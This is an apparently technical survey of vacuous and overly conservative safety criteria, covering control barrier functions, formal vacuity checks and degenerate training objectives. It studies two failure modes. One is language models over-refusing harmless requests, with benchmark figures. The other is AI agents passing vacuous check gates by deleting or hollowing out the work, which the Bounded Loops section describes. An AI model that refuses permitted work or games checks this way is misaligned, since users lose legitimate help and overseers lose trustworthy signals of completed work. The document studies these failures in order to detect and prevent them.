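# Vacuous and Overly Conservative Safety Criteria: How Optimization Produces Them, How to Detect Them and How to Prevent Them

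## What a safety criterion is and how it can be met without being useful

A safety criterion is any rule, learned or written, that sorts a system's states, actions or outputs into allowed and forbidden. Speed limits are safety criteria, and so are the trained habits that lead a chatbot to refuse a question about explosives. A criterion can let no violations through and still make the system useless, so counting violations, the obvious way to judge a criterion, is not enough. For example, an email filter that deletes every message lets no spam through, but it also deletes all the mail its user wants. Criteria for robots, language models and self-driving cars can fail in the same way, though usually less visibly.

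### Three kinds of criterion

A drone that must not hit a building can be unsafe even while it is outside the building, because its momentum may carry it into the building before it can stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is unsafe even though it has not hit anything. The paper calls the states that currently break no rule the constraint set. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which a controller can keep the system within the constraint set forever. For a vehicle heading straight at a wall, with distance d left, speed v and a maximum braking rate of one unit, the stopping distance is v²/2, so the largest possible safe set consists of the states with v² ≤ 2d. From any other state short of the wall, no input can prevent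 a crash.

Engineers often describe a safe set with a control barrier function, which is a function of the system's state. Its sign shows whether a state is in the safe set, and a condition on its rate of change limits the inputs a controller may use. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) starts from h = ‖p − p₀‖² − D², where p is the drone's position, p₀ is the centre of an obstacle and D is the required distance from that centre. This h is positive outside the forbidden circle and negative inside it. Because the controller sets the drone's acceleration, not its position, Rahmadiansah adds a condition on speed, ḣ + αh ≥ 0, where α is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller. A filter passes on each steering command that respects these limits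 and replaces any other with the nearest command that does. In simulation, the unfiltered drone came up to 1.594 metres inside the required distance, while the filtered drone stayed outside it, at times by a millimetre or less.

For language models, the criterion determines which requests get an answer. It may be a tendency the model learned in training or a separate classifier that screens requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the examples "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A good criterion blocks an answer to the first and allows an answer to the second, although both contain the alarming verb "shoot".

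The remaining kind is the learned harm constraint, a limit on behaviour that a program infers from demonstrations, labels or feedback. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate such constraints from expert demonstrations because many rules of careful driving are hard to write as mathematics. Suppose a program is told that a careful driver wants to get home quickly. It plans the fastest trip, which passes a queue of traffic on the hard shoulder. The driver never does this, so the program marks the shoulder as forbidden and plans again. *How To Not Drive* (2021) builds on a basic procedure that works this way. The procedure finds the combination of situation and action that appears most often in the program's own plans and never in the expert's record, and adds it to the constraints. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022),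 in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, applied a related method to real highway driving. Their method adjusts the constraint until the program's behaviour matches the expert's.

These cases differ in how we can tell whether the criterion is right. For the drone, physics determines which states are safe, at least within a model of the drone. For the chatbot, people have to judge which requests are harmful, and they sometimes disagree. For the driver, the only evidence is a record of what one person did, and a manoeuvre can be missing from it because it is dangerous or because the driver never needed it.

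### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists studying programs that run several processes at once distinguished avoiding harm from doing useful work. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Lamport observed that a proof of correctness has to establish two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as the program stopping with a wrong answer, and a liveness property states that something must happen, such as the program eventually stopping. Lamport's *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

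*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions.

- P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point and nothing can undo it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies P. However long the good thing has failed to arrive, it still could.

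They then proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the proof, let S be the smallest safety property that contains a given property P, and let L be all executions except those that are in S but not in P. An execution is then in both S and L exactly when it is in P. L must be a liveness property, because otherwise some opening stretch would have all of its continuations in S and outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that contains P, which contradicts the choice of S. A demand such as "serve every customer and never leak a password" therefore always splits into a part about harm and a part about service, and an engineer who checks only the part about harm leaves the service unchecked.

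A safety criterion that only forbids bad outcomes is often very easy to satisfy. Mutual exclusion, a standard safety property, requires that two processes are never simultaneously in their critical sections, the stretches of code that only one process may run at a time. In *Session 9 Liveness* (2024), part of a course on specifying algorithms, Lamport notes that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section meets this requirement trivially. *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, makes the general point that doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property. For example, a drone that never takes off hits no buildings, and a language model that refuses every request (blanket refusal) gives no dangerous instructions.

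Adding a liveness property does not always fix this. Alpern and Schneider discuss "leads-to" properties, which require that any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. For example, every request for service must eventually be served. This property holds on an execution in which no request ever occurs, so a test on that execution would pass without providing any information about the quality of the service. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which a criterion is met because its requirement never applies. Engineers who verify hardware and software have formal tests for it.

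Inaction does not satisfy every safety property. The technical definition includes deadlines, because a finite part of an execution can show that a deadline has been missed. Lamport notes that even "this happens in less than a billion years" is a safety property. A system that stays idle will miss any such deadline. Idleness is also physically dangerous in some machines. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

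A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay airborne, so its fallback has to be an active manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a modified F-16 with a safety filter whose fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. For a quadrotor, which can hover, the same framework's fallback is to slow to a standstill. In flight tests, it stopped a quadrotor travelling at over 100 km/h before it reached an invisible fence. With idle controls, a drone at that speed would have flown through the fence. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adds that, near mountains, a fixed-wing aircraft can reach a point where no input will prevent a crash long before the crash happens, which makes the mistake hard for a human operator to correct. Anyone who calls inaction the safe default therefore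 has to specify what inaction means in that system. Whether a chatbot's silence can also do harm is a harder question, and it matters for deciding how much caution is justified.

### Two errors and a yardstick

A criterion gives one of two verdicts on a case, and the case is either safe or harmful, so there are four outcomes.

| | Criterion allows it | Criterion forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| **Case is safe** | correct | false block |
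| **Case is harmful** | miss | correct |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful cases. The false-block rate is the number of false blocks divided by the number of safe cases. A false block is an over-refusal when the case is a request and the block is a refusal.

Neither rate is a useful score on its own, because anyone can reduce it to zero without examining the cases. Forbidding everything gives a miss rate of 0% and a false-block rate of 100%, and allowing everything gives the reverse. A rule that forbids cases at random with probability q has a miss rate of 1 − q and a false-block rate of q. These sum to one for any q, so only a sum below one is evidence that the criterion distinguishes harmful cases from safe ones.

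The error that a violation count ignores can matter more in practice than the one it counts. For the automatic system that rescued the F-16 pilot, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots have to put up with the system on every flight.

Permissiveness is how much of what is truly safe a criterion allows. For a finite set of requests, it is one minus the false-block rate. A safe set has no list of cases to count, so the natural yardstick is what Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel, the largest set of states within which some controller can keep the system forever. Similarly, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves that when a system follows a fixed motion rule, the safe set of every correct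 certificate lies inside one maximal set.

The yardstick can be applied to an example from Hobbs and colleagues, in which an object moves along a line. Its position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1, and its acceleration cannot exceed 1 in either direction. Their certified safe set is the ellipse 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v² ≤ 1, which they describe as valid but conservative. The constraint set is a square of area 4. Removing the states that are moving too fast to stop in time leaves a viability kernel of area 11/3. The ellipse has an area of about 2.74, so it covers about 75% of the kernel, and this is its permissiveness. A better certificate could have allowed the states in the other quarter.

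The same idea applies to commands instead of states. *Compositional synthesis of almost maximally permissible safety controllers* (2021) uses the fact that a maximal safety controller exists, which permits in each state every input that any other safety controller permits. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines the least restrictive filter as one that overrides a command only when the command would leave no safe future. Refusal has no comparable standard, so people who measure it have to rely on collections of requests that they have labelled harmless.

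### Vacuous, over-conservative and too weak

Suppose a manufacturer certifies that a drone starting anywhere in a set S will never crash. The certificate can disappoint its buyer in different ways.

If S is empty, the statement is vacuously satisfied, because no starting state could refute it. Under the usual definition, which Singletary and colleagues use, a set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, so the empty set qualifies. Hobbs and colleagues exclude this case by calling a control law safe only if it makes some nonempty set forward invariant.

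If S contains only hovering states more than fifty metres from any building, the certificate is true and informative, but the criterion is over-conservative because it rules out most of the flying that the drone could safely do. If S includes a full-speed approach to a wall, the certificate is false and the criterion is too weak.

A flight test may expose the weak certificate by producing a crash, but it cannot expose the over-conservative or vacuous one that way, because neither contains a state that leads to a crash. One has to compare S with what was achievable to find the over-conservative certificate, and check whether S is empty to find the vacuous one.

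A safety criterion can be vacuous without being strict. People tend to confuse vacuity with over-conservatism because extreme over-conservatism produces vacuity. If a model refuses everything, then "every answer it gives is harmless" is true only because it gives no answers. But the rule "no harmful request gets an answer" also holds in a system that answers everything, if the system receives no harmful requests. That criterion may turn out to be far too weak, and the lack of violations is no evidence either way.

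A single safety criterion can be both over-conservative and too weak. For example, a rule might forbid a drone to come within five metres of a wall at any speed. If the drone can brake at 10 metres per second squared, it needs only five centimetres to stop from one metre per second, but the rule forbids it to fly at that speed four metres from the wall. The rule allows it to fly towards the wall at 100 km/h from six metres away, although it would need about 39 metres to stop. Changing the margin can't fix both errors, because the rule ignores speed. A wider margin blocks more harmless flight, and a narrower one allows more flight that will end in a crash. A refusal rule that looks for the word "shoot" also makes both kinds of error, since it blocks a photographer's request and allows a would-be poisoner's. A constraint learned from a driver can do the same. The procedure described above may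 forbid a harmless lane that the driver happened never to use, while allowing a dangerous manoeuvre that the program's own plans never included, because nothing prompted the program to forbid it.

In real models too, refusing more benign prompts does not reliably go with giving fewer unsafe responses. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 language models with downloadable weights, measuring how often each refused benign prompts and how often it responded unsafely to toxic ones. (The second rate is close to a miss rate but not identical, because a model can answer a toxic prompt harmlessly.) Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, which is close to zero. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones that look dangerous, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and responded unsafely to 0.30% of toxic ones,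 while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. Those two models fit a tradeoff between refusal and safety, but others did not. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of benign prompts yet still responded unsafely to 11.70% of toxic ones.

The unsafe-response figures are less reliable than the refusal figures. Other language models graded the responses, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that two such judges agreed well about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. Still, the grading would have to be very wrong for Airavata's refusals to be well targeted. Judged by refusal rate alone, Airavata would have seemed the most careful model in the audit.

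## Vacuous satisfaction and the tests for it in formal verification

Model checking is an automated way of proving that a system meets a requirement. An engineer supplies a model of the system, with its possible states and the moves between them, and writes the requirement as a formula about behaviour over time. If the formula fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, an execution that breaks the requirement, which the engineer can inspect. If the formula holds, most tools return only a "yes", as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, points out. The engineer then has nothing to inspect, and the "yes" may be vacuous.

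### The replacement test

Suppose an office printer must eventually grant every request. In temporal logic this is G(req → F grant), where G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if, then". If the engineer forgot to connect any computers to the printer in the model, no request ever arrives. An if-then statement is true when its "if" part is false, so this one holds at every moment, and the printer would pass even if its code for granting requests were missing.

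Most early work used the definition of vacuity given by Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) restates it: a formula φ that holds in a model is vacuous in a subformula ψ if φ still holds whatever formula replaces ψ. The printer's formula is vacuous in "F grant" because it would still hold in that model if it said that a fire, rather than a grant, follows every request.

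Nobody can try every replacement, because there are infinitely many, but one is enough when ψ occurs only once. "F grant" is in a positive position, so making it harder to satisfy can never make the whole formula easier to satisfy. The constant "false" is the hardest to satisfy because it never holds, so if the whole formula still holds with "false" in that place, it holds with anything there. In a negative position, such as the "if" part of an if-then, the direction reverses, so the engineer substitutes "true".

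For the printer, the substitution gives G(req → false), which holds only if no request ever arrives. The model checker reports that this formula also holds, so the original pass was vacuous.

Suppose the engineer then connects the computers and the original formula still holds. The substituted formula now fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample, an execution in which a request arrives. Since the original formula holds on every execution, a grant must follow the request in this one. Beer and colleagues called such an execution an interesting witness. The engineer can read it and see a request being served, which a "yes" from the model checker does not show.

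The engineer can run the same test on "req". Because "req" is in a negative position, the engineer replaces it with "true". The formula becomes G(true → F grant), which requires grants to keep coming whether or not anybody asks. A printer that issues a grant every second on a timer satisfies this, so its original requirement is vacuous in "req". Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that an engineer could strengthen without making them fail. Both substitutions strengthen the printer's requirement. The first exposes a serious mistake in the model, while the second may only show that the printer does more than required.

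### Repeated subformulas, later definitions and cost

The algorithm of Beer and colleagues covered a restricted set of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to more expressive logics and examined formulas in finer detail. A subformula that occurs more than once is harder to test, because making it true can help satisfy the formula at one occurrence and hinder it at another. For example, the requirement "either p holds in every possible next state, or p fails in every possible next state" means that the present state determines the next value of p. Replacing both occurrences of p with "true" makes the formula hold trivially, and so does replacing both with "false", which suggests that p is irrelevant. But the formula fails if p is replaced with some q whose next value the present state does not determine, so p does matter.

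Under this definition, adding an unrelated variable to a model can also change whether a requirement is vacuous, a weakness that Armoni and colleagues found and Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss. For example, the requirement "if the lamp is on now, it will be on at the next moment" is vacuous in a model with a single state in which the lamp is on. Nothing changes in this model, so every formula keeps the same value, and the requirement holds whatever replaces "the lamp is on". If we add a clock bit that flips at every step and has no connection to the lamp, replacing "the lamp is on" with "the clock bit is 1" makes the requirement fail. The original requirement is then no longer vacuous, although the lamp behaves exactly as before.

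Armoni and colleagues responded with trace vacuity, which lets the replacement be any pattern of true and false values along an execution, even if no formula in the model describes that pattern. An alternating pattern is available with or without the clock bit, so the result is the same for both models. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that trace vacuity has a similar problem for branching-time logics, whose formulas can refer to the different possible futures at one moment. Their definition, bisimulation vacuity, tests the replacement in every model that behaves the same way as the original. It gives the same result as Beer and colleagues' definition whenever the subformula occurs once, so the printer test is unaffected.

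For requirements like the printer's, the check takes little computation. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard complexity results. The basic test multiplies the running time of model checking by at most the length of the formula, which is usually short. Repeated subformulas are harder to test. In CTL, a common branching-time logic, deciding whether one matters is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bisimulation vacuity is harder still in general, and the computation it requires can grow exponentially. But Gurfinkel and Chechik proved that checking for a vacuous pass reduces to ordinary model checking when the formula describes only what happens in all futures, as most safety requirements do.

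### How often requirements pass vacuously

Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure is one laboratory's rule of thumb from the 1990s, so it is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere. Still, it is high enough to justify a quick test. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) recommended checking for vacuity with every model-checking run.

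The evidence for the word "always" is weaker. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers in the published studies did not consider every vacuity a problem. They also note that some definitions require slow algorithms, so an engineer can wait a long time for results of no interest. The disagreement probably arises partly because later definitions count more cases as vacuous. The printer with no computers and the printer on a timer both satisfy their requirements vacuously, but only the first is obviously broken. Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on cases like the first, which engineers call antecedent failure because the "if" part of the requirement never comes true.

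A formula can also be so weak that no system could fail it. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate sentences into formulas. One sentence required a vehicle's speed to go above 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote such a formula, which meant "at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, then it stays above 100 for 20 seconds".

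A parked car satisfies this, because its speed is not above 100 and the if-then is therefore true, but so does every other car. The formula only requires the if-then to be true at one moment in the first 30 seconds, and it is true at any moment when the speed is at or below 100. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, then it stays above 100 for the 20 seconds after the start, so the if-then is true at the start. The participant should have written "and" instead of "if, then".

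No test drive could have revealed this mistake, since every car passes. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore check formulas before any system is involved, looking for those that are always true or can never be true, and for parts that make no difference. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* takes a similar approach to whole sets of requirements and treats vacuity as a defect of the requirements themselves. The printer's formula would pass such a check, because it does constrain a printer that receives requests. To catch such cases, Dokhanchi and colleagues added an algorithm that finds recorded test runs that satisfied the requirement only vacuously.

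### Requirements written by language models

Engineers now use language models to write hardware requirements, so the number of formulas that nobody has thought hard about is growing. Ankireddy and colleagues say that current techniques for this often produce vacuous assertions. None of the eleven earlier tools and methods they compared checked for vacuity. Users of those tools would therefore have had no warning of vacuous assertions, though the comparison doesn't establish how many there were.

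Their own system, LASA, gives a language model summaries of a chip's design and documentation and prompts it for properties. It discards properties that fail a set of vacuity rules, turns the rest into assertions and runs them through a commercial model checker. If the assertions leave too much of the design unexamined, LASA prompts the language model for more. The assertions reached about 88% coverage on average and exposed five bugs in a faulty version of the OpenTitan chip from a 2024 hacking competition.

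Without the vacuity filter, a generator that keeps every assertion the model checker proves would also keep the vacuous ones. Ankireddy and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their main model based on the share of its properties that the model checker could classify as proved or failed. A vacuous property that the filter missed would count as proved, so this measure can't show which model writes the most meaningful requirements.

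Coverage can be better evidence, depending on how the engineer measures it. Cone-of-influence coverage counts all the logic that could affect an assertion, so for the printer with no computers it would include the code for granting requests. Proof-core coverage is stricter and counts only the parts of the design needed to prove the assertion. The proof for that printer needs only the fact that no request arrives, so the granting code would show up as unchecked.

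### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

In reactive synthesis, an algorithm builds the controller from the requirement, and the solution can be vacuous even when the model contains no mistake like the printer engineer's omission of the computers. Such requirements often have the form "if the environment behaves, then the system behaves", because a controller can't be expected to succeed in every environment. A controller can therefore meet the requirement by making the environment misbehave.

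A mail robot has to pass through an automatic door that can't open while anything is pressed against it. The door might break, so the designer requires only that the robot keep delivering mail if the door keeps opening. One controller waits a metre back, drives through when the door opens and delivers the mail. Another parks the robot against the door forever. The door then never opens, so the "if" part is false and the robot meets the requirement without delivering any mail. Both controllers are correct, so an algorithm that looks for any correct controller may return either one. If it also minimises travel or the size of the controller, it will favour the one that parks the robot.

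The replacement test detects this after the fact, because the parked robot still passes when "false" replaces "the robot keeps delivering". Preventing it takes a different requirement. Deleting the "if" part makes the requirement too strict. The door may break, so no controller can guarantee delivery, and the algorithm finds no solution.

A better repair is to require that the controller never make the assumption impossible to satisfy. At every point, there must be some possible future in which the door keeps opening. The parked robot fails because it leaves no such future, and the waiting robot passes. Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness has the same form. But very poor controllers can still meet this requirement. A robot that leans on the door all day and steps back for one second every hour also passes, because the door could open during that second.

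The designer can instead rewrite the assumption to cover only what the door is responsible for, as in "if the doorway keeps being clear, the door keeps opening". When the robot parks against the door, the doorway is never clear, so this assumption is vacuously true and the robot must still make its deliveries. This works only if the designer foresees every way the robot could interfere. If the robot could also unplug the door, for example, the assumption would need another clause.

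Assumptions that something never happens can fail more dangerously. Suppose a warehouse robot must obey a speed limit on the assumption that nobody ever comes within a metre of it. The robot could drive slowly up to a worker, which would make the assumption permanently false and remove the speed limit. Requiring the robot to obey the limit until the assumption fails would not help, because the robot speeds only afterwards. The designer has to forbid the robot from approaching people that closely, or keep the speed limit in force even when people are nearby.

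### Checks that an AI agent can pass by deleting the work

An AI agent that edits files usually works under a program that decides when the task is finished. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study agents that get a limited number of attempts, with a separate check, called a gate, that accepts or rejects each result. They call a gate vacuous if it accepts when the files it should examine are missing or empty. An agent can pass such a gate on its first attempt by deleting the files.

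One of their own gates had this fault. The task was to repair accounts that did not balance, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, since its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions without a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions.

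Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from a list of known case reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear, and checked each citation the pattern found. If a made-up citation named a reporter missing from the list, the pattern didn't match it, so the gate found nothing to check and accepted the document. The file was full of text, but the gate's own search pattern excluded the citations it needed to check, and it was most likely to exclude fabricated ones.

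To measure such faults, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged copies of work that their gates had accepted, each in a known way, and counted how many of these mutants the gates still accepted. Unlike the replacement test, which changes the requirement, this method changes only the work, so it suits gates that are ordinary programs with no formula to edit.

Their catalogue has 69 loops, each consisting of a task, a gate and a limit on attempts. By the paper's count, the first set of mechanical mutations could reach 57 of them. The others needed software that might not be installed, forbade something instead of requiring it, or depended on how two files relate to each other. (The paper subtracts twelve exclusions but lists only eleven, which would leave 58 loops.) AI agents that saw the purpose of each task but not its gate wrote further mutants for ten loops, including at least one that the mechanical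 mutations could not reach.

The mutants exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. In 20 cases a gate accepted damaged work, and in 14 it still did so after a partial fix. In 11 a gate detected a problem but reported that it had been unable to run, and in 2 it rejected good work. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as cases of vacuity, but by their own breakdown at most 34 are wrong acceptances, and some gates may appear more than once.

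After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged files, 171 of them made mechanically and 38 written by agents. The true miss rate would probably be below 1.8% if those files were a random sample, but the same files had guided the repairs, so the result probably overstates how well the gates would catch new ones.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the same gates, unchanged, on new mutations. The earlier, mechanical mutations had emptied a file, filled it with blanks or replaced its contents with filler. The new ones removed a file's substance but kept its structure, leaving a document with headings and no text under them, or a program whose functions do nothing. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). One of the 14 was a data-processing agreement in which every clause had a heading but no content. The authors had earlier fixed the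 same fault in a gate for operating manuals but had not applied the fix to three similar gates.

The 23.3% depends on some judgement about what counts as damage. The gates at first appeared to wrongly accept 21 of 67 files, or 31%. The authors reviewed all 21 and removed seven that the gate had been right to accept, which left 14 of 60. One of the removed tasks required that a set of tests contain no fixed pauses, and emptying the tests does remove the pauses. If a requirement only forbids something, a gate has no grounds to reject an empty file, so a designer who wants the tests to survive has to require that too.

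The measuring program had a similar fault at first. It could read only one type of gate, so 24 loops with other types produced no result and were dropped from the count without any error. Later, 84 of 233 mutants were marked "could not run" and were also excluded, which removed many of the hard cases and made the miss rate look perfect. A search of 2,811 of the researchers' own software tests found 14 that could pass with nothing to examine. Three of these were security tests, including one that checks that no tool accepts a file path, which passed when there were no tools.

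The paper's remedy is to have a gate check that its subject exists before evaluating it. The repaired gate for the accounts checks that every original transaction is still there, so it also catches an agent that deletes only the awkward ones. But a gate that requires every original row to survive will reject good work in a task where removing duplicates is legitimate.

All of these gates came from one team, so the rates may not carry over to other software. The mutants also measure what a gate would accept, not how often an agent would try it. In a separate trial, four AI agents each attempted four of the tasks, and all sixteen attempts passed on the first try. The tasks were easy, and an agent that can fix a file in one attempt gains little by deleting it. Harder tasks, or training that rewards each pass, would make deletion more attractive.

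## Why minimising violations favours degenerate criteria

An agent that deletes files to get past a gate does not change the gate. But training often adjusts the criterion itself, and it can then reach zero violations more directly by making the criterion allow nothing. The argument that training tends to do this has four premises.

1. Training can change what the criterion allows.
2. The training objective counts violations and gives no credit for safe cases that the criterion allows.
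3. A criterion that allows nothing therefore gets a perfect score.
4. The training procedure can reach such a criterion, or drift toward it.

Each of the four premises can fail, but if all of them hold, we should expect training to produce a degenerate or nearly degenerate solution, such as an empty safe set.

### Fixed criteria, usefulness terms and anchors

The argument applies only to safety criteria that training can change, such as a neural network that represents a barrier function, or a language model whose refusals come from the same weights as its answers. Many criteria are fixed during training. A hand-written speed limit, for example, stays the same however long a driving program trains against it. The program may satisfy the limit by staying parked, but that is a fault in the program's behaviour, and an engineer can correct it without changing the limit.

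Real objectives also rarely penalise only violations. Companies train chatbots to be helpful as well as harmless. In control, *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin et al., 2023) shows that a loss made only of violations can reach zero with an empty safe set, but also reports that many earlier researchers had added a term that rewards including states known to be safe. So the people who build these systems mostly know about the problem, and few of them make the mistake that the simplest form of the argument describes.

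Adding a usefulness term to the objective does not guarantee that the criterion will avoid being overly conservative, because the term may reward the wrong cases. Suppose a chatbot's helpfulness training covers only recipes and homework. The chatbot can score perfectly on these and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, because nothing in the objective rewards answering harmless questions that look alarming. The term may also have too little weight, as in the threshold example below.

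Allowing nothing does not always give a perfect score either. The F-16 with an unconscious pilot needed an active manoeuvre, so a criterion that forbade every manoeuvre would have failed. A designer can also require the criterion to allow certain cases, called anchors. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method that infers what is forbidden from demonstrations. The method cannot forbid anything the demonstrator did, so it cannot forbid everything.

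But the anchors only change which solution is degenerate. Scobee and Sastry score a set of constraints by how probable it makes the demonstrated routes, relative to the other routes still allowed. Forbidding a route that nobody demonstrated can only raise this score or leave it unchanged. If the method may forbid any combination of state and action, it therefore scores best by forbidding every combination the demonstrator did not use. For the careful driver, this would ban every lane and speed missing from the record. Scobee and Sastry recognise this and restrict which constraints their method considers.

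### A threshold example

Suppose a filter scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold t. Harmless and harmful requests both have normally distributed scores, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap.

The designer has to say how bad a miss is. Let the harm weight be the number of false blocks that would be as bad as one miss, and let k be the harm weight times the odds that a request is harmful. The average cost per harmless request is then

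k × (miss rate) + (false-block rate) = kΦ(t − 2) + 1 − Φ(t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Lowering the threshold slightly catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. At the best threshold these effects balance, which means that kφ(t − 2) = φ(t), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Taking logarithms gives t = 1 − ½ ln k. If the harmful mean is m instead of 2, the same steps give t = m/2 − (ln k)/m.

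| Harmful mean | k | Best threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 100 | −1.30 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.08% | 20% |
| 2 or 4 | false blocks cost nothing | none (block everything) | 0% | 100% |

A filter that blocks 90% of harmless requests looks much like one trained without any usefulness term, but the causes and remedies differ. At k = 100 the objective does penalise false blocks. The filter still blocks so much because misses carry a heavy penalty and its scores separate the groups poorly. If better scores raise the mean score of harmful requests to 4, false blocks fall to 20% with the same k. Without a penalty for false blocks, better scores do not help, because a lower threshold always removes a few more misses. An engineer who can't see the objective could test which cause applies by improving the scores, retraining,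 and checking whether the false-block rate falls.

The example also shows that a weak usefulness term may do little to prevent blanket refusal. With a harmful mean of 2 and k = 100, the best threshold has a loss of about 0.95, and blocking everything has a loss of 1. Training that gets within 5% of the lowest possible loss could therefore end in blanket refusal. With a harmful mean of 4, the lowest loss is about 0.28, so blanket refusal would be clearly worse than the best threshold.

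A large k can also arise by accident. Suppose a designer considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false block, and 1% of real requests are harmful. The odds that a request is harmful are then 1 to 99, so k is about 1 and the filter should block about 16% of harmless requests. If the designer keeps the same harm weight but trains on a dataset that is half harmful, the odds become 1 to 1, k becomes 100, and the filter blocks 90% of harmless requests. Whether a k of 100 is ever right is partly an ethical question, but here it comes from the makeup of the training data.

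### Whether training reaches the degenerate solution

An objective can have a useless best solution that training never reaches. Researchers in anomaly detection have dealt with such objectives for years because they often use one-class classifiers, which learn what is normal from normal examples alone.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced a method called Deep SVDD. It trains a neural network f to turn each normal example x into a point f(x) close to a centre c, by minimising the average of ‖f(x) − c‖² plus a small penalty on large weights. A new example counts as anomalous if its point lands far from c. Unfortunately, the network can bring the distance to zero by ignoring its input and sending everything to c. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and they identified three features that make it possible:

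- If training can move c, the network can set all its weights to zero. It then gives the same output for every input, and c can move to that output.
- If a layer has a bias term, a constant that it adds whatever the input, the network can set that layer's weights to zero and use the bias to reach c.
- If a unit's output has an upper or lower limit, the unit can sit near that limit for every input and so act as a bias term.

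They therefore fixed c before training, removed the bias terms and used units without such limits.

When an objective ignores one kind of error, training is free to make that error. Deep SVDD's objective rewards pulling normal examples towards a centre and gives no credit for keeping anomalies away from it, so a collapsed detector can map every example to the centre and flag nothing. A violation count has the opposite degenerate solution, which is to forbid everything, because it rewards keeping harmful cases out but not letting safe ones in.

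Training does not necessarily collapse when a collapsed solution is available. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) put the bias terms back into the network, which makes the collapsed solution available again. In one test, the anomalies were photographs cut into four blocks and rearranged. At a low learning rate, which makes each training step small, the version with bias terms scored 66.0 and the standard version 65.6, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100. The available collapsed solution therefore did no visible damage. At learning rates ten and a hundred times higher, even the standard version collapsed to a single point, despite following the rules meant to prevent this. The scores are somewhat inflated because Chong and colleagues kept the best version from each run, and a run could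 have deteriorated afterwards. Still, the size of the training steps seems to have mattered more than whether the network had bias terms.

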